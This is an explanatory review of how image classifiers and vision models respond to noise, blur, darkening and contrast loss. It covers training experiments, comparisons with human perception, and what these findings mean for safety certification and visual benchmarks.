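Recalculating the statistics almost doubled the accuracy on noisy pictures. Inside a network, a ReLU removes the negative half of the noise and keeps the positive half, so the noise raises the average output instead of averaging out. Recalculation removes this distortion but not the noise itself.

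Recalculation lowered accuracy on brightened pictures by 8 points. There was very little to correct, and 32 pictures give only a rough estimate of the right values. *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) also reports that brightness was one of the two corruptions that benefited least.

The lack of any gain on low-contrast pictures is more surprising. It may occur because the benchmark pulls each picture towards its own mean. This shrinks differences within a picture but not differences in average brightness between pictures, so no single pair of statistics can restore both. Darkening by scaling shrinks both equally, so it should be easier to cancel, but none of these studies darkened the pictures.

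The method also works on larger photographs. Schneider and colleagues raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7% by using all the test pictures with the same corruption and severity, and to 48.6% by using only eight pictures at a time. All 25 standard ImageNet networks they tried improved. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) reports a similar result for ResNet-50, a mean corruption error of 60.3 compared with Schneider and colleagues' 62.2.

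Both the mean and the standard deviation matter. With no update, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 39.2%. When Benz and colleagues updated only the mean, accuracy fell to 37.2%, and when they updated only the standard deviation, it fell to 34.2%. Updating both raised it to 48.7%.

Fixed statistics are not the main cause of the errors, however. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 without normalisation layers, and its mean corruption error was 72.0, only slightly better than the ordinary network's 76.7. They conclude that a network without batch normalisation has the same mismatch, but that it is harder to correct because it is spread through the weights.

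Training on far more data removed nearly all the benefit of recalculation. For a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet, recalculation lowered the mean corruption error from 66.6 to 56.7. For the same design trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, it lowered the error only from 51.7 to 51.6. A network can evidently learn from varied photographs much of what recalculation would otherwise provide.

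### Lighting in the training photographs

Ordinary photographs show the same kinds of object in sun, shade and lamplight, so a network that trains on them has to give a bright dog and a dim dog the same label. Standard training often adds to this variety by randomly altering the pictures. Lohn notes that all five networks in the study's darkening tests had been trained with changes in colour intensity. Even so, the VGG networks were fairly stable under darkening and Inception was not.

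The last column of Benz and colleagues' table fits this explanation. Training on brightened pictures raised accuracy on them by only 1 point, so ordinary training had already taught the network nearly everything it needed to classify them. The same approach raised accuracy by 54 points for noisy pictures and 11 points for low-contrast ones.

Geng and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly. They trained networks with and without biases on extra copies of the pictures, scaled by the same multipliers as in the test. The networks with biases then did about as well as those without at multipliers from 0.25 down to 0.01, and did badly only at extremes such as 0.001. Networks with biases can therefore learn to handle very dark pictures if their training includes some. This again depends on software that keeps fractional pixel values, because an ordinary image file scaled by 0.01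 has only four brightness levels left, from 0 to 3.

Hu and colleagues found that training a ResNet-50 with AugMix also made it more accurate on photographs with altered brightness. Mandal and colleagues' plant-disease network, which had trained only under controlled lighting, is consistent with the idea that less varied training makes a network more sensitive to brightness.

Training data can also explain why networks tolerate darkening only up to a point. Very dark pictures seem to be rare in the large training collections, so networks learn from many moderately dim pictures but hardly any nearly black ones.

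### Comparing darkening with contrast reduction

Contrast reduction keeps the order of the pixels from darkest to brightest, just as scaling does, but it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 37 points in ImageNet-C. Preserving that order is therefore not enough to protect a network.

Much of the apparent difference in damage between darkening and contrast reduction arises because researchers tested them at different strengths. Even the mildest contrast setting in ImageNet-C is harsher than the strongest darkening in Hu and colleagues' test. At equal strength the two changes do similar damage, both in Hu and Shi's results for ResNet-50 at a factor of 0.6 and in Sayem's scores over a wider range. AlexNet was somewhat more sensitive to added grey, which lowered its score by 11 points, compared with 7.6 for added black.

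Darkening would therefore probably hurt ResNet-50 badly at the settings ImageNet-C uses for contrast. In Hu and colleagues' test, ResNet-50 lost 3 points with scaling by 0.6 and 6 points with scaling by 0.5. Geng and colleagues' network with biases lost far more at smaller multipliers, although those pictures may have been low in contrast rather than dark.

When Saxena and colleagues darkened pictures to a tenth of their original brightness, the newer vision-language models they tested lost very little accuracy, though on easier questions. The test didn't vary the models' biases, normalisation layers or training data one at a time, so it can't show which of these made the newer models more tolerant.

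## Experiments that change the training images

If networks misclassify noisy and blurry images because they trained on so few of them, adding such images to the training set should fix the problem. It usually does, at least for the exact damage added. Whether the benefit extends to other damage depends on details such as the strength of the noise and what other images the training set includes.

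### One kind of damage at a time

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained 20 networks, nearly identical to ResNet-50, from random starting weights. They used photographs from their 16 everyday categories, which cover about a fifth of ImageNet. Nine networks each trained on a single version of the pictures, such as clean colour, low contrast or blur. Nine more each trained half on uniform noise and half on one of those versions. The last two trained on every version except one, to test whether training on many versions prepares a network for a version it has not seen.

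Two of the versions were uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns some pixels black or white and leaves the rest unchanged. The two look similar to people. The table gives percentage accuracy at medium strengths: 5% contrast, blur with a σ of 7 pixels, uniform noise with w = 0.35, and salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of the pixels. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

| Trained on | Clean colour | Low contrast | Blur | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper |
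|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (People) | 88.5 | 47.6 | 49.8 | 45.6 | – |
| Clean colour | 96.7 | 13.1 | 21.1 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Low contrast | 50.0 | 89.4 | 29.9 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Blur | 86.1 | 39.8 | 92.6 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Uniform noise | 8.1 | 29.0 | 20.6 | 80.3 | 6.2 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 10.4 | 28.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 79.4 |
| Clean colour and uniform noise | 97.9 | 46.3 | 25.1 | 84.6 | 6.2 |
| All but uniform noise | 95.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 11.0 | 78.6 |
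| All but salt-and-pepper | 95.9 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 71.5 | 13.6 |

Each network beat people by a wide margin on the type of damage it had trained on. The network trained on blur classified 92.6% of the blurred pictures correctly, while people classified 49.8% correctly. The damaged pictures must therefore have contained enough information to classify them, and an ordinary convolutional network could learn to use it.

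Training on one kind of noise hardly helped with the other. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 79.4% on it but only 10.2% on uniform noise, and the network trained on uniform noise was at chance on salt-and-pepper noise. Training on more varied images barely helped, as a network trained on eight versions of the pictures, including salt-and-pepper noise, scored only 11.0% on uniform noise, which was not among them.

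The noise-trained networks also failed on clean photographs, with accuracies of 8.1% and 10.4%. Clean pictures aren't damaged, so unfamiliarity alone was enough to cause these failures. The first network's low accuracy may be partly due to contrast, because the pictures with uniform noise were also grey and had only 30% contrast. A network trained on equal parts clean and noisy pictures did well on both, so one network can learn to handle both.

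### Gaussian noise that carried over

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got a much more encouraging result in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in every batch. They also tuned the strength of the noise. The best single value was a σ of about 0.5, stronger than any noise in ImageNet-C.

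The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over the benchmark's five severity levels. For the last column, the strength of the training noise was chosen at random from those same five levels.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise, σ = 0.5 | Noise, five strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 67 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | 64 |
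| Glass blur | 27 | 38 | 33 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 43 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 60 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 41 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 45 |
| Average of the 12 corruptions without noise | 42.3 | 47.1 | 45.2 |

Training on Gaussian noise more than doubled accuracy on impulse noise, the benchmark's version of salt-and-pepper noise. It also improved accuracy on blur, pixelation and compression, with almost no loss on clean pictures. Yin and colleagues had found losses of 9 or 10 points on contrast and fog after noise training, but in this experiment the contrast score didn't fall and the fog score fell by only 2 points.

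The two studies differ in so many ways that it's hard to say which difference mattered. Rusak and colleagues point to the much stronger noise in the 2018 training. Salt-and-pepper noise affected between 0% and 95% of the pixels, with an average of 44%, so many of the training pictures must have been close to useless. The 2018 tests were harsher too. At 30% contrast, uniform noise with w = 0.35 is equivalent to σ ≈ 0.67 on a full-contrast picture, compared with 0.38 at the harshest setting of ImageNet-C. A network could become much more resistant to moderate noise and still perform at chance in the 2018 test.

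Starting from a trained network also seems to help, since Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained from scratch. Including clean pictures in training protects accuracy on clean photographs, but it doesn't by itself make the learning carry over to other kinds of noise. The 2018 network trained half on clean pictures and half on uniform noise still scored only 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise.

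*Data Augmentation in Training CNNs* (2023) also found incomplete transfer between kinds of noise. Networks trained on Gaussian or speckle noise were still not robust enough against salt-and-pepper noise. The paper recommends either filtering out salt-and-pepper noise beforehand or alternating the two kinds of noise during training.

Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to generate the noise. This generator learns the distribution of random pixel changes that fools the classifier most, and the classifier trains against it. A new generator periodically starts from scratch so that the classifier doesn't adapt to just one pattern. Accuracy on corruptions other than noise rose only slightly, from 47.1% to 47.7%, but resistance to noise improved a lot. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the median Gaussian noise needed to produce a wrong answer had a σ of about 0.10. This rose to about 0.19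 after training on Gaussian noise and about 0.35 after training against the generator.

Training against ordinary adversarial attacks made classifiers less accurate on corrupted images. One ResNet-50 trained this way scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, 10 points below the normally trained version, and its accuracy on low-contrast images fell from 39% to 8%. Difficult training images make a network more robust only if they are difficult in a way that resembles the damage it will meet.

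### Training on blurred pictures

People see blur all the time, because vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze and the eye takes a moment to refocus, whereas the photographs in ImageNet are mostly sharp. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) asked whether this difference explains some of the other differences between networks and people.

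Jang and Tong trained three versions of each of eight convolutional networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50. The first version was trained only on sharp pictures. The "weak blur" version imitated the blur that people experience when they shift their gaze, which Jang and Tong estimated from eye-tracking recordings of everyday tasks such as making a sandwich. About 69% of its pictures were sharp, 21% had a blur of 1 pixel, and stronger blurs were increasingly rare. In the "strong blur" version, blurs of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels were equally common, so four pictures in five were blurred.

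Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 corruptions in the full ImageNet-C set. The strong-blur networks were much better on every kind of blur and every kind of noise, even though they had never trained on noise. They did not improve on contrast reduction, fog, snow or frost. This pattern fits the idea that blur-trained networks depend less on fine detail. Saikia and colleagues addressed both groups of corruptions by training one network with added noise and blur and another with changes in contrast, then averaging their outputs.

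The result seems to contradict the 2018 table, where the blur-trained network scored 7.3% on uniform noise. The strength of the test noise is again a likely reason. A network that has learned to use coarse structure benefits as long as that structure stands out from the noise, and much of it may not have stood out at the strength used in 2018.

Blur training also made the networks somewhat more like people. Their mistakes agreed better with human mistakes on the 17 sets of altered pictures from 2021. When shape and texture conflicted, the strong-blur networks chose the shape more than 60% of the time, compared with about 96% for people. The networks' internal responses also better matched brain scans of people looking at clear, filtered and noisy pictures. In recordings from single neurons of macaque monkeys, blur training improved the match in the early visual areas, V1 and V2, but made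 no difference in V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, later areas that respond to more complex shapes.

An earlier study, *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida, 2023), found less benefit. Training on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures brought networks' tolerance of blur close to the human level, but improved their use of overall shape only slightly or not at all. The strength of the blur may explain the different results, since Jang and Tong's weak-blur networks also showed only a small shift towards shape.

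Babies start with blurry vision that sharpens over months, so several researchers have tried giving networks blurred pictures first. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) proposes 13 passes through the training set with a blur of 2 pixels, then 27 with 1 pixel and 160 with the original pictures. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) applies a similar progression to models that learn from videos without labels. It reports that the blur-to-sharp order improved robustness to corruptions, as did two other features of infant vision, a shift from grey to colour and smoothly changing scenes.

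For networks that learn from labelled photographs, the order of blurred and sharp images seems to matter less than continued exposure to blur. Yoshihara and colleagues saw little benefit in training on blurred images before sharp ones. Jang and Tong had earlier found that networks trained in this order could recognise blurred objects at first but quickly lost the ability once the images became sharp. Fine detail is so useful for classifying sharp photographs that a network apparently stops relying on anything else. People don't lose the ability in this way, perhaps because they keep seeing blur in everyday life.

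### How many damaged pictures it takes

A recent experiment suggests that damaging a small share of the training pictures is enough to improve robustness. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. They damaged from none to all of the 45,000 training pictures with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise or Gaussian blur, at three strengths each. They repeated every run ten times and tested the networks on clean pictures and on a test set in which every picture had the same damage.

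| Damage to the test pictures | Trained on clean pictures only | With 10 to 20% damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper, 20% of pixels | about 25% | about 91% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 pixels | about 20% | above 80% |

Accuracy rose substantially when even 5% of the training pictures had Gaussian noise. For all three kinds of damage, the gains levelled off beyond about 10%. Training with salt-and-pepper noise affected accuracy on clean pictures only slightly, leaving it at 91% or 92% whatever the proportion. Blurring a large share of the training set lowered it more, especially at the two higher strengths.

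The gain on blur is impressive given that the pictures are only 32 pixels wide. A 2-pixel blur at that size is equivalent to a 14-pixel blur at the usual 224-pixel width.

The experiment also used only one network design and ten categories. Its main limitation is that Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested each network only on the kind of damage it had trained on, which is the easy case in every study of this type. The 10% figure therefore doesn't measure performance on new kinds of damage, and it may not hold for ImageNet, where the task is much harder.

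### Pictures from the web

If a small share of damaged pictures is enough, a large web collection could supply it by accident. If only 1% of the pictures in LAION-400M were visibly noisy or blurred, that would still be 4 million pictures, more than three times the size of the ImageNet training set.

Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M and found pictures with noise and blur. They also measured how much benchmarks differ from that collection, using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a neural network's responses to two sets of pictures and is lower when the sets are more similar. The distance from LAION-400M was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own benchmark, which uses types of damage they invented. ImageNet-C is evidently no longer very different from the pictures used to train models on web data.

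They then repeated the classic training experiment on a modern model, a large vision transformer first trained on about two billion captioned pictures. They trained it further on 336,000 photographs with the invented damage. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Damage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overlaid stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
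| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Glitch | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| None | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Familiarity with the damage raised accuracy by about 30 points on average, so even a model of this size loses a lot of accuracy when the damage is new. But the scores in the "before" column are far above chance (again 6.25%), while the ResNet-50 of 2018 scored about 6% on unfamiliar noise. The two tests aren't equally hard, but web-scale training does seem to give a model some general resistance to damage, in addition to what it gains from experience with particular kinds.

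Other factors matter more than the size of the training collection. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) measured how 1,174 ready-trained models respond to Gaussian noise. Four of these models share one design, a medium-sized vision transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and differ only in their training. Three were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million pictures. "AugReg" is a training recipe that relies more heavily on random alterations of the pictures.

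| Training | Clean (%) | With noise (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AugReg | 79.2 | 62.2 | 16.9 |
| ImageNet-21k, original recipe | 81.8 | 60.9 | 20.9 |
| ImageNet-21k, AugReg | 84.5 | 71.2 | 13.3 |
| ImageNet-21k, revised AugReg | 85.1 | 74.5 | 10.6 |

The model trained on the larger collection with the original recipe was slightly less accurate on noisy pictures than the AugReg model trained on ImageNet alone. When the recipe was the same, training on the larger collection raised accuracy by 9 points. The recipe therefore mattered at least as much as the number of pictures.

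Training on web pictures doesn't guarantee resistance to noise either. In the same survey, vision transformers from the CLIP family, trained on captioned web pictures, coped worse with Gaussian noise than transformers trained on labelled photographs. Kim, Kawano and colleagues attribute this to the constants used to standardise the input. CLIP divides pixel values by about 0.27 and many other transformers divide by 0.5, so a given change in the picture is up to 1.91 times as large when it reaches CLIP's first layer. This explanation is incomplete. Dividing by a smaller number raises the upper limit on the effect of a worst-case change, but it scales up the image signal and the noise equally, so the ratio between them stays the same.

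Studies of other kinds of unfamiliar pictures also suggest that scale alone does not explain robustness. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compared six web sources of training data for CLIP. No source was best on every test, and combining sources often produced a less robust model than using the best one alone. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's robustness to new collections of photographs did not extend to other robustness tests and came partly from overlap between the training and test pictures.

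A direct test would be to remove the noisy and blurred pictures from a web collection, train a model on the rest and measure how much resistance is left. None of these studies did that, so the share of resistance that comes from accidental exposure is still unknown.

### How much the training set explains

The training set can account for nearly all of the difference between a classifier's accuracy on Gaussian noise and on raised brightness. Ordinary training had already prepared ResNet-50 for raised brightness, but its accuracy on Gaussian noise was 39 points lower. When Rusak and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's five noise strengths, the gap shrank to 1 point.

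That doesn't prove that a shortage of noisy pictures was the only cause, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. The design of a network matters too. Kim, Kawano and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 on the same photographs of aircraft, changing only how an early layer summarises small groups of neighbouring values. Taking the average instead of the maximum raised accuracy on noisy pictures from 27% to 43%, because averaging cancels some of the noise, while taking the maximum keeps its peaks. On photographs of birds, the same change raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

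Unfamiliarity also can't explain why some new kinds of damage are so much worse than others. Li and colleagues' transformer scored 88% on images with the luminance checkerboard and 25% on images with stickers, though both were new to it. Stickers hide parts of the object, while the checkerboard only makes them lighter or darker. The training set seems to determine most of the accuracy a network loses to ordinary noise and blur, but the harm from an unfamiliar change also depends on how it alters the picture.

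Changing the training images is least effective for photographs taken in real low light. Training on recaptured pictures recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost on prints. Real low-light photographs combine noise, darkness and lost grey levels in proportions that vary with the camera and the scene, so it's harder to put the right examples into the training set.

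## What the pattern shows about human-like perception

Many networks misread noisy and blurry pictures that people can still recognise, yet lose little accuracy when someone darkens the picture by computer. It is tempting to conclude that they don't see as people do. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. People and networks meet the same change to the same pictures.
2. Their losses of accuracy differ.
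3. Different losses reveal different processing.
4. Therefore networks process pictures differently from people.

"Processing" here means the steps from a picture to a name for the object in it. Whether a machine has a mind or experiences is a separate question. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, distinguish between tools and models. A calculator is an excellent tool for long division but a poor model of how a child does it. Likewise, a network can label photographs very well without working as human vision does.

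### The evidence for a difference

The early tests showed that noise hurts older networks far more than people and can make the networks give nearly every picture the same label. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that at one noise strength, people still named 50 to 60% of the objects correctly while every network tested was close to chance. Networks also seem to draw on a wider range of spatial frequencies than people do. Even for the best of the 52 models from 2021, error consistency with people was only about half the level between people.

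Wichmann and Geirhos also describe two kinds of failure that involve no noise or blur. When researchers searched for viewpoints that networks misclassify, accuracy fell from 70 or 80% to below 20% for most networks, though the published examples are easy for people to recognize. ResNet-50 also misclassified a photograph of bananas as a crocodile after an attacker changed each pixel by at most 1% of the full range. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change this small could fool a person in the same way. Nobody knows for certain, because the usual search for such changes relies on calculations inside the network that can't be run on a brain.

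They then propose a thought experiment with two sets of pictures. The first contains pictures made by adversarial attacks or taken from odd viewpoints, on which people do well and networks could score 0%. The second contains distorted pictures on which people consistently do badly and networks do well. They argue that it would be impossible to collect both sets if people and networks recognised images in similar ways.

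The second set is weaker evidence than the first. Selecting pictures by their results can separate almost any two observers. Two people fail on partly different pictures, so one could collect a set that Ann gets right and Ben gets wrong, and another set with the reverse. Requiring people in general to fail makes the selection stricter but doesn't eliminate it. An adversarial attacker, by contrast, can start from nearly any picture.

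Wichmann and Geirhos conclude that networks are promising but not yet adequate models of human object recognition. They quote Bowers and colleagues, who see "deep problems with neural network models of human vision", and the opposing view that networks are the best current models of visual processing in the primate brain. They think these views conflict partly because people want different things from a model. Networks predict the labels of ordinary photographs better than any earlier model did, but they don't make the same mistakes as people, and they are so complicated that they explain little.

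### Whether people and networks meet the same change

A person and a network can get different visual information from the same picture. As Firestone (2020) points out in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, human vision is sharp and colourful only at the centre of gaze. A network, however, may receive every part of the picture at the same resolution.

People and networks also bring different experience to the task. Xu and colleagues note that people learn from a lifetime of varied sights rather than a fixed training set, so a change can be new to a network and familiar to a person. This argument is convincing for blur, since everyone sees blur daily, and Dodge and Karam's networks came close to people at most strengths once they had trained on degraded pictures. It is less convincing for noise. Few people have probably had much practice with grey, low-contrast photographs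 that have a random number added to every pixel, yet mild noise lowered their accuracy by only about 5 points in 2017. People evidently apply something they learned elsewhere, whereas the networks of 2018 could barely apply what they had learned from one kind of noise to another.

Because the noise and darkening differ in severity, it is hard to tell whether a network is unlike people in handling darkness better than noise. People might show much the same contrast, with heavy grain doing harm and moderate dimming doing almost none. Checking this requires human results on both, but none of the laboratory comparisons tested people on evenly darkened pictures after giving their eyes time to adjust. Comparisons on noise alone avoid the problem, because people and the network see the same pictures with equally strong noise.

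### Whether the losses still differ

On noisy images, the large gap between people and networks is found mostly in older networks. The best models of 2021 were already more accurate than people. Wichmann and Geirhos complain that vision scientists keep studying outdated networks. At a 2022 conference, 13 abstracts mentioned AlexNet, then ten years old, and five mentioned a transformer.

Closing the gap doesn't make the models human-like. Xu and colleagues infer that if a distortion harms a model more than it harms people, the model probably relies more on the features that the distortion damages, and if it harms the model less, the model probably uses features that people ignore or give less weight. The best model in Li and colleagues' tests far outdid the best person on the luminance checkerboard. By the logic of the original argument, that is as much a sign of different processing as the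 earlier failures under noise. A model that goes from worse than people to better than people must match them at some point, but it need not process images any differently when it does.

A model can also match people's accuracy while misreading different pictures. In Xu and colleagues' data, one participant's misreading of a distorted picture predicted another participant's answer better than it predicted any model's.

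### Whether different losses reveal different processing

Firestone objects to this step, using the distinction in linguistics between competence and performance. Competence is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance is how it behaves on a given occasion. A fluent speaker, for example, may say "swimmed" by accident and still know the right form.

Research on infants shows that poor performance can hide knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, they stared longer at the floating ones, apparently because they had expected them to fall. They dropped toys because they had poor control of their hands. Working around a physical limit can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because their vocal tracts can't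 produce it, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Firestone recommends placing human limits on machines, placing machine limits on people, and fitting the task to each. Several of the vision experiments take similar steps. Geirhos and colleagues limited people to a brief glance. Wolff and colleagues blurred OpenCLIP's input roughly as the eye would. People had higher error consistency with each other than with OpenCLIP, and the blur closed more than half of that gap. That part of the gap therefore came from the model's input, not from how the model processed it. Chandhok and colleagues found breed information inside a model that then named the wrong breed. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a similar result by Hu and Frank, who showed that extra task demands can mask what a model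 can do.

Some failures remain under fairer conditions. ResNet-50 still did far worse than people under noise even when Geirhos and colleagues allowed for correct answers ranked below its top one. Mummadi and colleagues greatly improved a network's accuracy on blurred pictures without changing its filters, but they had to readjust it on pictures with the same blur. It seems too generous to call this a hidden ability, because people need no readjustment and a network that needs it can't yet do the task, even if it has most of what the task requires.

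The opposite mistake is to overrate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses a case study to show how a human point of view can distort the interpretation of results. The best protection is to test people on the same pictures, since people also fail when the noise or darkness is strong enough.

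How much accuracy a classifier loses under noise, blur or darkness is weak evidence about how it processes images, because the loss could come from unfamiliarity with such images, the form of the input or the way of answering. The pattern of mistakes is better evidence. If classifiers and people are similarly accurate but their errors overlap little more than expected by chance (low error consistency), the difficulty of the task cannot easily explain the difference. The models tested so far probably do not perceive images as people do, but their losses under noise and darkness are not the best evidence for this.

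### Why tolerance of darkness is weak evidence

A network's tolerance of darkness is weak evidence of human-like sight, even though people also recognise a dog in dim light, because simple arithmetic can produce the same tolerance. A network without biases that receives pixel values directly would give a darkened picture the same label as the original even if its weights were random and it couldn't recognise anything.

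An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × P(result if human-like) / P(result if not)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a network is human-like, or odds of 1 to 4. If 90% of human-like networks and 80% of other networks tolerate darkening, learning that this network does too multiplies the odds by 1.125 and raises the chance to 22%. If 80% of human-like networks but only 10% of others made human-like mistakes, learning that this network made them would multiply the original odds by 8 and raise the chance from 20% to 67%.

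The mechanisms also look different, since human eyes adjust to the dark while a typical classifier applies the same constants to every picture. In Kotseruba and Tsotsos's tests, the strongest classifier could identify most objects in photographs so dark that people could only guess. If anything, such extreme tolerance suggests a difference from human sight.

### Judging difficulty by eye

People often judge by eye whether a picture is good enough for a machine. This can mislead them, because damage that looks slight, such as the mildest glass blur in VLM-RobustBench, can harm a model's performance more than heavy darkening. Someone screening camera footage this way might discard dim frames that the model can handle and keep slightly blurred ones that it can't.

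Xu and colleagues connect this with trust. Users can predict when to double-check a model that fails where people fail. If its mistakes follow a different pattern, their own sense of which images are difficult is a poor guide, even when the model makes fewer mistakes than they do. The remedy is to test the model itself on the relevant kind of damage, at several strengths.

### Brittleness and safety certification

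Regulators need such measurements before they approve a system for an aircraft or a car. Lohn argues that neural networks aren't nearly reliable enough even in familiar conditions and that they get worse gradually in unfamiliar ones, so the usual complaint that AI is brittle misdescribes the problem.

Safety standards set levels that correspond roughly to tolerable failure rates, although some warn against reading the levels this literally for software. In aviation, these rates range from about one failure in a thousand hours for minor systems to one in a billion hours for critical ones. The least strict level for cars is one failure in a million hours. A classifier that looks at ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so it would need an accuracy of about 99.999997% to fail only once in a thousand hours. The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 fell far short of this, with accuracies in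 the upper 80s.

This comparison is too harsh, because one wrong label need not cause an accident. Lohn points out that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts, for example by combining two components certified to a middling level, provided that they fail independently. Noise and darkness can make failures less independent. If a camera's picture is grainy in one frame, it will probably be grainy in the next, so looking again may not help. Using two similar networks may not help much either. If two networks were each right 70% of the time and failed independently, both would be wrong on 9% of pictures. With an error consistency of 0.711, which Geirhos and colleagues measured between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, both would be wrong on about 24%. A person and a network with the same accuracies and a consistency of 0.068 would both be wrong on about 10%. Making different mistakes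 from people therefore makes a network a better partner for a human observer, although it also makes the network harder to predict. Both consistencies were measured on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, so these percentages are only illustrative.

Gradual decline is common, but the evidence is mixed enough that a certifier can't assume it. Besides the image tests, Lohn cites a speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, that mostly made fewer errors than people on clear recordings of text read aloud. On recordings with real background noise, it got 21.6% of the words wrong, while people got 11.8% wrong. Lohn calls the decline comparable to that of humans, which is generous given that the recogniser made nearly twice as many errors. Mandal and colleagues' plant-disease classifier got abruptly worse between two neighbouring noise levels, which is closer to what most people mean by brittle.

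Where decline is gradual, a certifier can at least estimate the risk. Lohn suggests sorting operating conditions by how far they depart from the training data, then estimating how often each occurs and how well the system does in it. The overall error rate is

E = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

where p is the share of time spent in a condition and e is the error rate there. Suppose a system errs on one picture in 10,000 in good conditions and one in 100 under heavy noise, and that noise affects 1% of pictures. Good conditions then contribute 0.000099 to the total and noise contributes 0.0001, so the rare condition causes half of all the errors. A test set with no noisy pictures would miss them.

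Detecting unfamiliar input is not enough either, because a car without a steering wheel has to do something even when its camera gives it a picture unlike any in its training. Present driver-assistance systems can hand control back to a person. Lohn also considers licensing AI as regulators license drivers, by examination and supervised experience, but doesn't expect this soon. A fleet running identical copies of a network lacks the variety that makes human drivers less likely to all make the same mistake.

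### Errors on easy questions

The strongest models have improved greatly in the six years since Lohn's figures, but they still make mistakes on simple questions about pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and under the strictest score a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly on repeated tries.

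The top five models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each solved every family at least some of the time. On the strict score they averaged 85.8%. Even the single-try error rate, one in 25 to 50 elementary questions, would meet only the lowest level in the general industrial standard that Lohn describes for systems in occasional use.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% and miscounted objects 23%. Rojas also reports that 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%, included pictures. These questions account for at least 73% of the errors, so an error was about twice as likely on a question with a picture as on one without. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with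 visual questions than with text questions.

The 73% figure doesn't describe all the mistakes that models make, because Kelly and colleagues selected their starting questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to a person. The exam therefore collects cases where people misjudge how hard a question is for a model. Its main visual errors concern where things are and how many there are. It doesn't measure tolerance of noise, blur or darkness, so a model could match people on grainy photographs and still miscount the mugs in a clear one.

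Models had similar problems on two other recent benchmarks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 short questions that ordinary people can reliably answer from the picture alone, and current models showed consistent weaknesses on them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts errors by type for four pairs of systems on 387 tasks, comparing models alone with models in an agent loop, which lets them work in repeated steps. The loop reduced misidentified objects and people from 181 to 147 and misjudged sizes and distances from 137 to 105, but cases where a model mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space only fell from 102 to 101.
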